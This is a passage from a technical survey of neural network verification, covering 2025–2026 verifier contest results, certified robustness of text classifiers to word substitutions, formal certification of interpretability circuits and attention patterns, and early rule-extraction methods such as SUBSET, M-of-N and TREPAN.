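The output is minus the distance between s and 51. Since s is always even, the maximum is −1, and any input with 25 or 26 ones reaches it. Proving this by splitting on one input at a time takes far longer. While at most 25 inputs are fixed, the others can take fractional values that make s exactly 51, so the upper bound is still 0. No case can close until 26 inputs are fixed, when there are 2^26, or about 67 million, cases.

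Splitting on the two hidden units does not help, because s = 51 belongs to both sides of the split. Splitting on the number of inputs equal to 1 finishes the proof in two cases. If at most 25 inputs are 1, then s is at most 50. If at least 26 are 1, then s is at least 52. In both cases, the distance from s to 51 is at least 1. The number of cases therefore depends on finding the right quantity to split on, as well as on the size of the network.

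Because the general problem is NP-complete, no method of choosing splits is likely to keep the number of cases small for every network. Even networks that compute the same function can take different amounts of computation to check. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its ReLUs are undecided, which makes the same property harder to prove. In the 2025 contest, the winning program solved 171 of that benchmark's 220 problems.

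### What verifiers solved in 2025

In the annual contest, programs have a fixed time to check each property, such as "the output stays below this limit". A program can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample, or leave it undecided. An analyst who wants a range can repeat such tests with different output limits, as Dutta and colleagues did with Reluplex.

Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. The regular track had 16 benchmarks. An extended track had nine others, which fewer than half of the participants had voted to include in the regular track. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems, or 95%. That average is somewhat inflated, because 1,080 of the problems came from one benchmark with very small networks. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks from both tracks.

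| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small images, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 175 of 200 |
| Small images, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 129 of 200 |
| Image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 of 200 |
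| Traffic signs, mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | up to 480 s | 43 of 45 |

All 124 regular problems that α,β-CROWN left unsolved involved image classifiers. The designers had removed the easiest problems from several of these benchmarks, so the percentages are not success rates for typical images. In the traffic-sign benchmark, all 43 solutions were counterexamples, so α,β-CROWN did not prove any network there safe.

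The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of those problems let only one pixel change. In another benchmark, five programs solved all 32 problems for networks with up to 67 million parameters, but these networks had only two inputs, each varying from −2 to 2. The second result is more relevant to bounding outputs over wide input ranges, but it depends on having very few inputs.

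The sentence benchmark's designers embedded variations of each sentence as vectors, and the programs checked a 30-dimensional box around those vectors rather than every possible wording.

One benchmark does require every input to be 0 or 1. It encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, with 2 to 100 variables, and uses extra units to reject fractional inputs. Three programs solved all 100 problems at these sizes, even though the general problem is NP-complete. PyRAT found a satisfying input for each of the 50 satisfiable formulas but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsatisfiable, which fits the earlier point that excluding every input may need a long proof.

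A program can also give wrong answers. In one benchmark, the designers hid a counterexample in each of 50 problems. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 properties as proved and CORA wrongly reported 18. SobolBox, which estimates ranges by sampling and local search, gave 33 wrong answers on the 3-SAT problems. It uses its inner estimate as an outer bound, and its developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound".

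### The July 2026 results

The 2026 contest had 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones, with time limits averaging about 141 seconds per problem. Ladner and colleagues list 13 programs, and α,β-CROWN again came first. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 regular problems (94%) and left 209 unsolved or wrongly answered. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 solved. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines several of the methods described above, including branch and bound on a graphics processor.

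SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples using gradients and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. Because it does no splitting, it gives a rough idea of what splitting adds.

| Program | Counterexamples found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 |

The winner found only 17% more counterexamples than SuperSimple but proved more than three times as many properties. The two differ in more than splitting, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and is counted as taking part in 17 benchmarks, against 24 for the winner. Still, one would expect the larger gap to be in proofs, because gradient search is often enough to refute a property, while proving one requires verifying every case.

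SobolBox gained a separate mode for problems with binary inputs and outputs. This mode never reports a property as proved, because its random search cannot rule out a counterexample among the combinations it has not tried.

Some problems still take too long to solve, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. For one new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It failed to finish 2,994 of them, or 5%, and those runs alone used nearly 35 days of computing time. For pixel changes of up to 2/255 on small colour photographs, widening the network raised the unfinished share from 6.6% to 14.3%.

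### Certifying a circuit inside a network

Researchers also use these verifiers to check explanations of how a network works. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly accounts for some behaviour. To test one, researchers replace the values of all components outside the circuit, which is called patching, and compare the result with the full network's output. Most methods make this comparison on a finite sample of inputs, so the circuit may fail on inputs close to those tested.

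Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a proof instead of a sample to check that a circuit matches the full network. They choose some reference inputs and a small region around each. Throughout those regions, the circuit's output, computed with all other components held at fixed values, must stay within δ of the full network's output. To check this, they join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with shared inputs. A verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs, which is an output range problem.

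In the running example, how closely a circuit matches the network depends on the input region. Suppose the circuit keeps the first ReLU and sets the second to 0. The difference between the network and the circuit is then ReLU(x1 − x2). If each input can vary by up to 0.1 around (0, 0.8), x1 − x2 is always negative, so the circuit matches the network exactly. Over the whole box, the difference can be as large as 2.

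The result can depend on the values at which the other components are fixed. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a further guarantee, in which the circuit receives a reference input while the other components take the values produced by any input in a chosen region. The joined network then needs two inputs, one for the circuit and one to generate the patched values. A single check can also cover both guarantees.

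Smaller circuits are easier to understand, so the method removes components one by one and verifies the circuit after each removal. For a network with g components, one pass takes about g checks. Repeating the passes until no single component can be removed may take about g² checks. A binary search takes about log g checks, but it guarantees only that at least one component in the resulting circuit cannot be removed.

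A circuit can be larger than necessary even if no single component can be removed. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which a network has two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and its output equals x2. One circuit for this network has three components, which output x2, x1 and x1. It combines them with exclusive or, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Removing any one component changes the result, but removing both copies of x1 does not, because they cancel. The same difficulty stops a search over discrete inputs that changes only one input at a time.

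Hadad and colleagues applied their method to image models, using α,β-CROWN as the verifier. They report that the method produced circuits with proven guarantees, while circuits found by sampling stopped matching the network when the input changed even slightly.

A certified circuit also bounds the full network's output. If the circuit's output lies in [2, 3] throughout a region and the certificate gives δ = 0.1, the network's output lies in [1.9, 3.1] there. The verifier still has to analyse the full network to issue the certificate, but the certificate can save work afterwards when an analyst wants ranges for many smaller sets of inputs within the same region.

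## Replacing a set of symbols with a continuous region

Splitting on discrete inputs can create as many cases as there are combinations. Bounding methods for continuous inputs avoid this, because one calculation covers a whole region. To use them on text, an analyst replaces the list of allowed words at each position with a continuous region that contains their embeddings:

1. For each position in the sentence, list the original word and its allowed substitutes.
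2. Enclose their embeddings in a region. The smallest box runs from the lowest to the highest value of each coordinate. The convex hull, the smallest region that contains the words and every straight line between its own points, fits more closely.
3. Let the vector at each position lie anywhere in its own region, whatever the other positions do, and propagate this product of regions through the network.

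If a sentence uses only allowed words, each word's vector lies inside the region for its position. The product of these regions therefore contains every such sentence, so an outer bound over the product holds for all of them.

The description is short because each position has its own region. If each embedding has 300 numbers, a box takes 600 numbers to describe, and the boxes for a 100-word sentence take 60,000. With three options per word, that sentence has 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, variants. Each additional word adds 600 numbers to the description and triples the number of variants.

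### Three words in two dimensions

Suppose a position allows three words, with embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0, −1). The running example network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), outputs 2 for A and 1 for B and C, so the output range over the words is [1, 2].

The convex hull is the triangle with corners A, B and C. The smallest box containing it, with x1 from 0 to 1 and x2 from −1 to 1, has twice the triangle's area.

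| Region | Exact range of y | Bound from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| The three words | [1, 2] | |
| Triangle | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| Box | [0, 2] | [0, 4] |

A linear function over a triangle reaches its extremes at the corners, so checking the three words shows that x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie in [−1, 1] throughout the triangle. Each ReLU therefore outputs at most 1. In the box, x1 + x2 reaches 2 at the corner (1, 1) and x1 − x2 reaches 2 at (1, −1), so the interval bound rises to 4, even though neither corner is a word.

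Both regions also contain (0, 0), halfway between B and C. No word has this embedding, but the network outputs 0 there. So even an exact solver could not prove the rule "y is at least 0.5" over the triangle, although the rule is true for every word.

Splitting the list of words solves this. If the word is B, y is 1. If it is A or C, the region is the line between them, where x1 − x2 is always 1, so y is at least 1. But a long sentence may need such splits at many positions, and the number of cases to check then again grows exponentially with the number of positions split.

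### Boxes around synonyms

Two groups applied interval propagation to text in 2019. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, used the smallest box around each word's substitutes. The two tasks were to decide whether an IMDB film review was positive and, in SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each word had at most eight substitutes, which were its neighbours in a set of word vectors designed to keep opposites apart. With these substitutions, the median review had 10^31 variants.

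They also considered giving all neighbouring words the same embedding, which would make substitutions harmless. But neighbours of neighbours would then have to share it too, and the resulting chains would have put 19,122 of 50,000 words in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

The table gives the percentage of test examples classified correctly under substitution, for a convolutional network tested on IMDB and a simpler network, which adds up word vectors, tested on SNLI. A genetic algorithm searched for harmful substitutions, so accuracy under its attack is an upper limit on the share of examples that withstand every substitution, and the certified share is a lower limit.

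| Task | Training | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| | With random variants added | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| | Certified | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| SNLI | Ordinary | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| | With random variants added | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| | Certified | 75.0 | 72.7 |

For the network given certified training, which minimises the interval bound on the error, the true share on IMDB lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. For the network trained on random variants, it could be between 0.3% and 35.2%. Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI.

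Part of the improvement came from changing the embeddings. Jia and colleagues passed each word vector through a trained layer before computing the box, so that training could arrange the vectors of substitute words in a shape that a box fits well. When they left out this layer or computed the box before it, the IMDB network never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on development data.

Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours. But the method certified almost nothing for networks trained in the ordinary way.

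### Limiting the number of substitutions

A product of boxes lets every word change at once, which is too loose if the rule allows only a few changes, such as three typing errors. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, built a region for up to δ word or character changes.

Let x0 be the vector for the whole original sentence, and let p1, p2 and so on be the vectors for the sentences with exactly one change. The region is the convex hull of x0 and the points x0 + δ(p − x0), which move each single change δ times as far. A sentence with δ changes at different positions is the average of δ of these points. For example, with δ = 2, changing the first and second words gives

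x0 + (p1 − x0) + (p2 − x0),

which lies halfway between x0 + 2(p1 − x0) and x0 + 2(p2 − x0). Fewer changes put some of the weight on x0. The number of corners is one more than the number of possible single changes, whatever δ is. The stretched corners usually represent no sentence, so this region also contains impossible inputs.

To bound the first layer, the method runs every corner through it and records each unit's lowest and highest value. Ordinary interval propagation then bounds the remaining layers.

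The tasks were to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST) and the topic of news articles (AG News). In some settings, the variants were few enough for Huang and colleagues to test them all, which gives the exact share of sentences that withstand every change. The table gives percentages for SST with up to three typing errors, where one sentence could have 1,436,026 variants.

| Training | Unaltered text | Under attack | Every variant tested |
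|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| With random variants | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| With attacks | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Certified | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

Testing every variant showed that the network trained on attacks was less robust than the certified one, though the two had seemed equally robust under attack. The attack had missed some typing errors, such as changing "seen" to "sern", which reversed a verdict. Using synonyms instead of typing errors produced far fewer variants, at most 5,136 per sentence, and the two networks were close, at 74.6% and 76.5%.

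The interval bounds were again very loose for networks without certified training. Huang and colleagues suspected that substitutes were too far apart in the embedding space. When they switched to embeddings that place synonyms close together, the share of examples they could verify rose by up to 33.2%, even with ordinary training.

### From small networks to transformers

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) extended linear relaxation to general network designs, including transformers, in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. The resulting bound is linear in the embeddings, so its lowest value over real sentences is easy to find, as with a single linear unit, and finding it requires only the embeddings of real words.

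Suppose the best substitutes at four positions would lower the bound by 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. If the rule allows two substitutions, the bound falls by 1.4, whereas a region that lets all four words change would lower it by 1.7. Xu and colleagues do this calculation with dynamic programming, one position at a time. The bound can still be loose because it comes from a relaxation.

They tested sentiment classifiers on SST-2, a version of the film-review task, with up to six substitutions. A transformer with ordinary training classified 82.0% of unaltered sentences correctly. Linear relaxation verified 65.0% for one substitution and 38.7% for six, while plain intervals verified only 0.6% in both cases. Certified training raised the verified share for six substitutions to 77.4% but lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences to 78.5%. Without certified training, no method verified more than 0.6%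 for the older recurrent network they tested.

Interval bounds still did not work for larger transformers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable interval result for BERT, a widely used transformer whose depth makes the bounds too loose.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certified BERT without a continuous region. The method randomly substitutes words in the input and combines the model's answers to the resulting sentences. It then uses statistics of these answers to certify that no allowed substitution changes the combined prediction. This requires only the model's outputs, but the certificate applies to the combined classifier and does not bound the original network's output.

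Work on smaller networks has continued. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, bound how fast the output of a recurrent or convolutional network can change, and how fast that rate can itself change. If each embedding coordinate j moves by at most r_j, their formula limits the change in output to

sum of M_j·r_j + ½ × sum of T_jk·r_j·r_k,

where M_j is the largest possible slope for coordinate j, and T_jk is a limit on the second derivative for coordinates j and k. They report 90.7% certified accuracy on a set of Yahoo texts, about 23.4% above an earlier method that used only slopes. But if M_j limits the slope everywhere in a box, the first sum is already a valid bound, and the second can only widen it. The benefit therefore seems to come from training, which penalises both M and T and so produces a smoother network.

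Boxes around synonyms are still in use. Xie and Alanwar built them from up to eight neighbours per word for their Mamba-type models. They also tested boxes shrunk towards the original word, which give tighter bounds but may leave out the substitutes.

### Testing explanations of a language model

Researchers can also use convex regions to test whether an explanation of a model still holds when someone rewords the text. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a small network called an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. Each of its hidden units often responds to several unrelated topics, so researchers train a replacement network with many more hidden units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. They then label each feature with a topic. A sparse autoencoder is a replacement that reproduces the token's vector at some layer, while a transcoder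 reproduces the MLP's output from its input.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound how far these replacements depart from the language model. Their error bound is a number δ such that every coordinate of the replacement's output is within δ of the correct value throughout a region. As with the circuits that Hadad and colleagues certified, finding this bound is an output range problem for the difference between two networks.

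In principle, the region starts as a product of convex hulls around each token's synonyms, and the verifier propagates it to the layer of interest. Verifiers do not yet scale to the whole model, and the bounds usually become too loose on the way. The study therefore builds a separate region at each layer:

1. Choose a target word in a sentence and make paraphrases by changing earlier words.
2. Run the language model on each paraphrase and record the target word's vector at that layer.
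3. Take the smallest box around the recorded vectors.

The certificate covers every vector in the box. It does not prove that every combination of synonyms produces a vector inside the box, so it is not yet a guarantee about all rewordings of the sentence.

Verification-aware training, which penalises the size of the region that the errors can occupy, lowered the certified error bound by about 90% for a sparse autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2. But the bounds remained large. In one set of tests, the median after training was about 50, and a quarter of the sentences had bounds above 870. In the median box, no coordinate could move more than 0.69 from the centre. For very small boxes, in which each coordinate could move by only 0.01, training raised the median bound from 11.0 to 30.4.

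Ladner and Althoff also checked which of the 20 strongest features stay in the top 20 throughout the box. They computed the lowest and highest value of each feature. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 other features have a highest value at or above its lowest value. Only two or three of the 20 passed this test, even after the special training.

They attribute this to the language model itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of paraphrases that replaced a single word. The test may also undercount the stable features, because it assumes that all the rivals can reach their highest values together. The rivals depend on the same vector, so this may be impossible.

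The same caution applies to their searches for failures. One example starts from a request to "culture a sample" and replaces "someone" with "somebody". In the language model Gemma 2 2B, a gradient search then removed all four biology-related features from the top eight. But the search was for the worst vector in a region around the recorded ones, and there may be no sentence that produces it.

The researchers propose to cover the whole model by verifying one layer at a time. The proof would hold if every possible output of each layer fit inside the next layer's box. So far the boxes are too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

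### Certificates for attention patterns

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, also from September 2026, examines attention instead of replacement networks, mainly whether the token that receives the most attention stays the same throughout a region.

The two studies represent regions differently. Ladner and Althoff use zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached by adding fixed vectors to a centre, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of these factors, which suits attention because attention multiplies numbers that depend on the same input. For example, if two numbers are 1 + a and 1 − a, with a between −1 and 1, their product is 1 − a², which lies in [0, 1]. With intervals, each number is represented only as [0, 2], so the shared factor is lost and the product's range becomes [0, 4].

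The method also uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the largest. Without the constraint on the sum, the first two could tie at 0.5.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method certified that the most-attended token would stay the same when every embedding coordinate could move by up to ε. The last column gives the percentage in which an attack failed to change that token, which is an upper limit on the true percentage of cases in which it cannot change.

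| Model and layer | ε | Polynomial zonotopes | CROWN | Intervals | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second | 0.002 | 92.5 | 51.2 | 3.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-2, first | 0.001 | 70.2 | 43.5 | 52.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-2, second | 0.001 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 26.9 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 41.1 | 0.8 | 10.7 | 90.9 |

Polynomial zonotopes did best in every row, but the gap to the attack grew with depth and model size. Each example took about 45 minutes on GPT-2 medium. Beyond the first layer, the method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation. It estimates the approximation error by sampling and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Attacks found no false certificate in 450 tests, but sampling does not prove a bound on the error, so the results for later layers are not strictly outer bounds.

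The certificates can still distinguish parts of a model that look alike on single inputs. Earlier research had identified two attention heads (parallel attention steps within a layer) in GPT-2's first layer as tracking repeated words. With ε = 0.0005, the method certified the most-attended token in all 60 test sentences for one head, but in only one for the other.

In BERT-tiny, even the two closest tokens differ by 0.030 in some coordinate, so a region with ε = 0.002 around one reaches only about 7% of the way to the other. A certificate for such a small region therefore does not cover any word substitution.

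Another test on BERT-tiny used a region around five paraphrases of equal length, up to 3,500 times as wide as the small region. The method certified the most-attended token in 43–57% of cases for one first-layer head and 0–57% for the other, depending on the set of paraphrases. The region contains all five sentences, but because the same five factors control every position, it need not contain a sentence that takes its first word from one paraphrase and its second from another. A product of convex hulls would contain such a sentence.

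## Grouping interchangeable inputs by their weights

A continuous region around a list of words also contains vectors that represent no word, which loosens the bounds. Another way to avoid testing every combination is to keep the inputs discrete and treat those with nearly the same effect as interchangeable. Then only the number of ones in each group matters, as with the equally weighted inputs earlier.

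Researchers developed this idea around 1990 while trying to turn trained networks into readable if-then rules, a task called rule extraction. Their networks had symbolic inputs, such as the letters of a DNA sequence, and sigmoid units whose outputs were close to 0 or 1. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the same motivation, noting that people can often examine even a small network's behaviour only one input at a time.

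### Rules that hold whatever the other inputs do

Suppose a unit is on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t, and off otherwise. A rule for the unit fixes the values of some of its inputs, and is valid if those values turn the unit on whatever values the other inputs take. As for any single linear unit, the sign of each other input's weight determines which value of that input makes the sum smallest. To test a rule, an analyst sets the other inputs to those values and checks that the sum still exceeds t.

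Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives an example with five binary inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a threshold of 9. Three rules cover every case in which the unit is on:

- x1, x2 and x3 are all 1.
- x1 and x2 are 1, and x5 is 0.
- x1 and x3 are 1, and x5 is 0.

In the first rule, the named inputs add up to 14. The other inputs can lower the sum to no less than 10, which is still above 9. Without the condition on x3, the sum could fall to 6, so the shorter rule would be invalid.

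Each test is quick, but n inputs give 3^n possible rules, because a rule can require each input to be 1, require it to be 0 or leave it out. For a single unit, the sign of each weight removes one of these three options, which leaves 2^n rules. With ten inputs, that reduces 59,049 rules to 1,024. Craven explains that this reduction is not generally available for rules that connect a whole network's inputs directly to its output, because an input can raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another.

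### The SUBSET algorithm

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, call the direct search SUBSET. In its simplest form, it tries single inputs, then pairs, then triples, and keeps every set that guarantees a sum above the threshold. It then removes any rule that a more general one covers. Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, describes an early algorithm of this type that also finds rules for when a unit is off.

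For example, a unit with ten binary inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 6.5 turns on when at least seven inputs are 1. SUBSET tries all 848 sets of six or fewer inputs without success and then accepts all 120 sets of seven. None of these 120 rules is redundant, because each is the only one that covers the case in which exactly its own seven inputs are 1. Even a perfect search would have to list them all. The single rule "at least 7 of the 10 inputs are 1" is equivalent to the whole list. For "at least 35 of 50", the list would contain about 2.25 trillion rules.

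Practical versions therefore stop early. Towell and Shavlik's version finds a limited number of sets of positively weighted inputs that exceed the threshold. For each, it looks for sets of negatively weighted inputs that would bring the sum back down, and adds the condition that no such set has all its inputs equal to 1. If it misses a positive set, no rule covers some cases in which the unit is on, and if it misses a negative set, a rule can be false.

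Limiting the length of the rules is another option, but it can still leave too many rules. Towell and Shavlik report that Saito and Nakano's 1988 method, which allowed at most four conditions per rule, produced more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

### M-of-N rules, step by step

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's lists often followed a pattern in which any M of N conditions were enough. Their M-of-N method looks for this pattern directly. They illustrate it in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991) with a unit that has seven inputs, A to G, and a threshold of 10.9. The weights of A, C and F are close to 6, and the other four are close to 1.

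1. **Cluster the weights.** Start with each weight in its own group and keep merging the two closest groups until no two are closer than 0.25. Here two groups remain.
2. **Average them.** Replace each weight with its group's average, which is 6.1 for A, C and F and 1.1 for the others.
3. **Remove groups that cannot affect the result.** The four small weights add at most 4.4. With one large input on, the sum is at most 10.5, which is too low. With two on, it is at least 12.2, which is enough. The small weights therefore never matter.
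4. **Re-optimise the bias.** Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, because the earlier steps can change when a unit is on. This example does not need it.
5. **Write the rule.** The unit is on if 6.1 times the number of ones among A, C and F exceeds 10.9.
6. **Simplify it.** The unit is on if at least 2 of A, C and F are 1.

If several groups remain, the rule is a weighted count. In an example from the 1993 paper, a unit is on if

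5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10.

The method checks 20 pairs of counts instead of 128 combinations of inputs. This produces three simple rules: two from the first group, one from the first and two from the second, or all three from the second. If simplifying would take more than five rules, the method keeps the weighted count.

Towell and Shavlik estimate that the method's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections per unit, while SUBSET's grows exponentially.

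The third step also includes a less cautious test, which sets a group's contribution to zero for each training example in turn. The method removes the group if this never changes the unit's state in a way that affects the classification. The group may still matter for a combination of inputs missing from the training data, so the resulting rules do not bound the unit over all allowed inputs.

### The error from averaging

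Averaging does not change a group's total when all its inputs are 1, but it can when only some are. If k inputs in the group are 1, the true sum lies between the total of the k smallest weights and the total of the k largest. Over all k, the largest possible error for a group with average weight w̄ is

E = ½ × (|w1 − w̄| + … + |wn − w̄|).

The error reaches E when the inputs with above-average weights are 1 and the rest are 0. The factor of ½ appears because the deviations above and below the average cancel.

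Suppose five of the ten weights are 0.9 and five are 1.1. Their average is 1 and E is 0.5.

| Inputs equal to 1 | Sum after averaging | True sum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 5.6 to 6.4 |
| 7 | 7 | 6.7 to 7.3 |
| 8 | 8 | 7.8 to 8.2 |

With a threshold of 6.5, "at least 7 of 10" is still exact. With a threshold of 6.8, averaging gives the same rule, but it is wrong for the ten combinations that contain all five inputs with the smaller weight and two of the others, because their true sum is only 6.7. To keep a guarantee, an analyst can record that eight or more ones turn the unit on, that six or fewer leave it off, and that seven requires checking which inputs are ones.

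The error can be large even when the merging distance is small. With 50 weights of 0.9 and 50 of 1.1, E is 5, so the averaged sum can be off by as much as 5, about the combined weight of five inputs.

The same calculation can bound the output of a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does. If unit j has a total averaging error of E_j across its groups and a weight of v_j into the output, averaging changes the output by at most the sum of |v_j| × E_j over all hidden units. The analyst can find the range of the averaged network by checking counts, then widen both ends by this amount to get an outer bound for the original. This amount covers only the error from averaging, so the bound is guaranteed only if the analyst skips both the step that removes groups using training data and the step that retrains the thresholds.

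Counting saves work only if some inputs are interchangeable in every hidden unit. Suppose one unit's weights group ten inputs into the first five and the last five, while another's group them into odd and even positions. Only inputs that share a group in both units are interchangeable, which leaves groups of 3, 2, 2 and 3. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 144 cases instead of 1,024 combinations. More units can split the groups further, until each group contains a single input and counting saves nothing.

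### Results on DNA sequences

Towell and Shavlik tested their method on two tasks from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene, using 106 examples of 57 letters each. One-hot coding turned each example into 228 binary inputs. The second was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it removes, using 1,000 examples of 60 letters each.

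The researchers used approximate rules from the biological literature to set these networks' structure and initial weights, then trained the networks on examples. The weights therefore started in clusters and mostly stayed clustered.

| Task | Rules from SUBSET | SUBSET's agreement with the network | M-of-N's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 322 | 87% | 99% |
| Splice junctions | 364 | 86% | 93% |

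The agreement figures are for training examples. One published M-of-N set for promoters came from a network with about 3,000 connections and has only nine rules, although several are weighted counts that take some effort to read. On new examples, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks in both tasks, and SUBSET's rules were significantly worse.

The M-of-N rules followed the networks much less closely on training examples that the networks misclassified, giving the same answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. Towell and Shavlik suggest that extraction removes small weights that fit accidents of the training data, and in some tests the rules classified new examples better than the network did. The rules are useful for learning about DNA, but not for finding the network's output range, because the small weights are part of the function the analyst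 wants to bound.

They also used the MONK's problems, the benchmark on which Thrun tested validity interval analysis. In the second problem, an example belongs to the class if exactly two of its six attributes have their first value. Describing this class takes 15 rules of six conditions each with ordinary conjunctions, but only "at least two, and not at least three" with rules that count. The method found the correct rules whenever the network learned the problem. However, with 7 of the 15 faulty sets of starting rules, the network could not learn its training data.

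Craven later adapted the method to networks that start from random weights, by adding a training penalty that pulls each unit's weights towards a few shared values. For promoters, it extracted an average of 8.2 rules, which were 88.9% accurate, compared with 92.1% for the networks. For NETtalk, an English pronunciation task, it extracted 17.5 rules, which were 83.0% accurate, compared with 87.0%. The NETtalk rules had more than 600 conditions in total, so having few rules does not guarantee a simple description. The penalty had almost no effect on the promoter results, but it removed about 108 conditions from the NETtalk rules.

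### Weight templates

An analyst who knows that a rule should have the form "at least M of N" still has many candidates to consider. For a unit with ten inputs, choosing any subset, negating any of its members and setting any count gives 393,660 possible rules. With 20 inputs, there are over 46 billion. Alexander and Mozer (1994), in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, reduce these totals to 30 and 110.

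The method compares the unit's weights with idealised patterns called weight templates. For inputs coded as −1 and 1, the template for "at least M of N" gives the N chosen inputs a weight of p or −p, gives all others a weight of 0, and sets the unit's constant to (1 + N − 2M) × p. For each N, the closest template uses the N weights that are largest in absolute value, so the method does not have to try other subsets. The sign of the unit's own constant then rules out many values of M. For each remaining template, a formula gives the best p, and the method chooses the template nearest to the actual weights.

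With this coding, the earlier unit with ten equal weights and a threshold of 6.5 has weights of 0.5 and a constant of −1.5. The template for "at least 7 of 10" with p = 0.5 has a constant of (1 + 10 − 14) × 0.5 = −1.5, so it matches the unit exactly.

When the match is not exact, the distance measures how much the weights differ, not how many inputs the rule gets wrong. In tests on new examples, the rules for predicting a US politician's party from voting records were 95.9% accurate, compared with 95.7% for the network. For promoters, a single rule requiring at least 5 of 13 listed letters was 87.6% accurate, compared with 94.2% for the network. Alexander and Mozer expect Towell and Shavlik's method to be more accurate in general, but to require training examples and more computation.

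### Growing a tree from queries

Analysing units one at a time produces separate rules that must still be combined. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) avoid this step by treating rule extraction as a learning problem in which the program can query the network for the class of any input. They report that this was more efficient than conventional searches for rules.

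*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes their later program, TREPAN, which builds a decision tree that classifies an input through a sequence of tests. Each test can be an M-of-N rule. To choose one, TREPAN starts with the best test on a single feature and adds one condition at a time, keeping M the same or raising it by one. It therefore makes a short series of local choices instead of searching through all possible rules for the whole network.

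If too few training examples reach a test, TREPAN generates more inputs that satisfy all earlier tests on that path and has the network label them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 inputs for each choice and limited each tree to 15 tests. The table compares TREPAN with C4.5, a program that learns trees directly from the training data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
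|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

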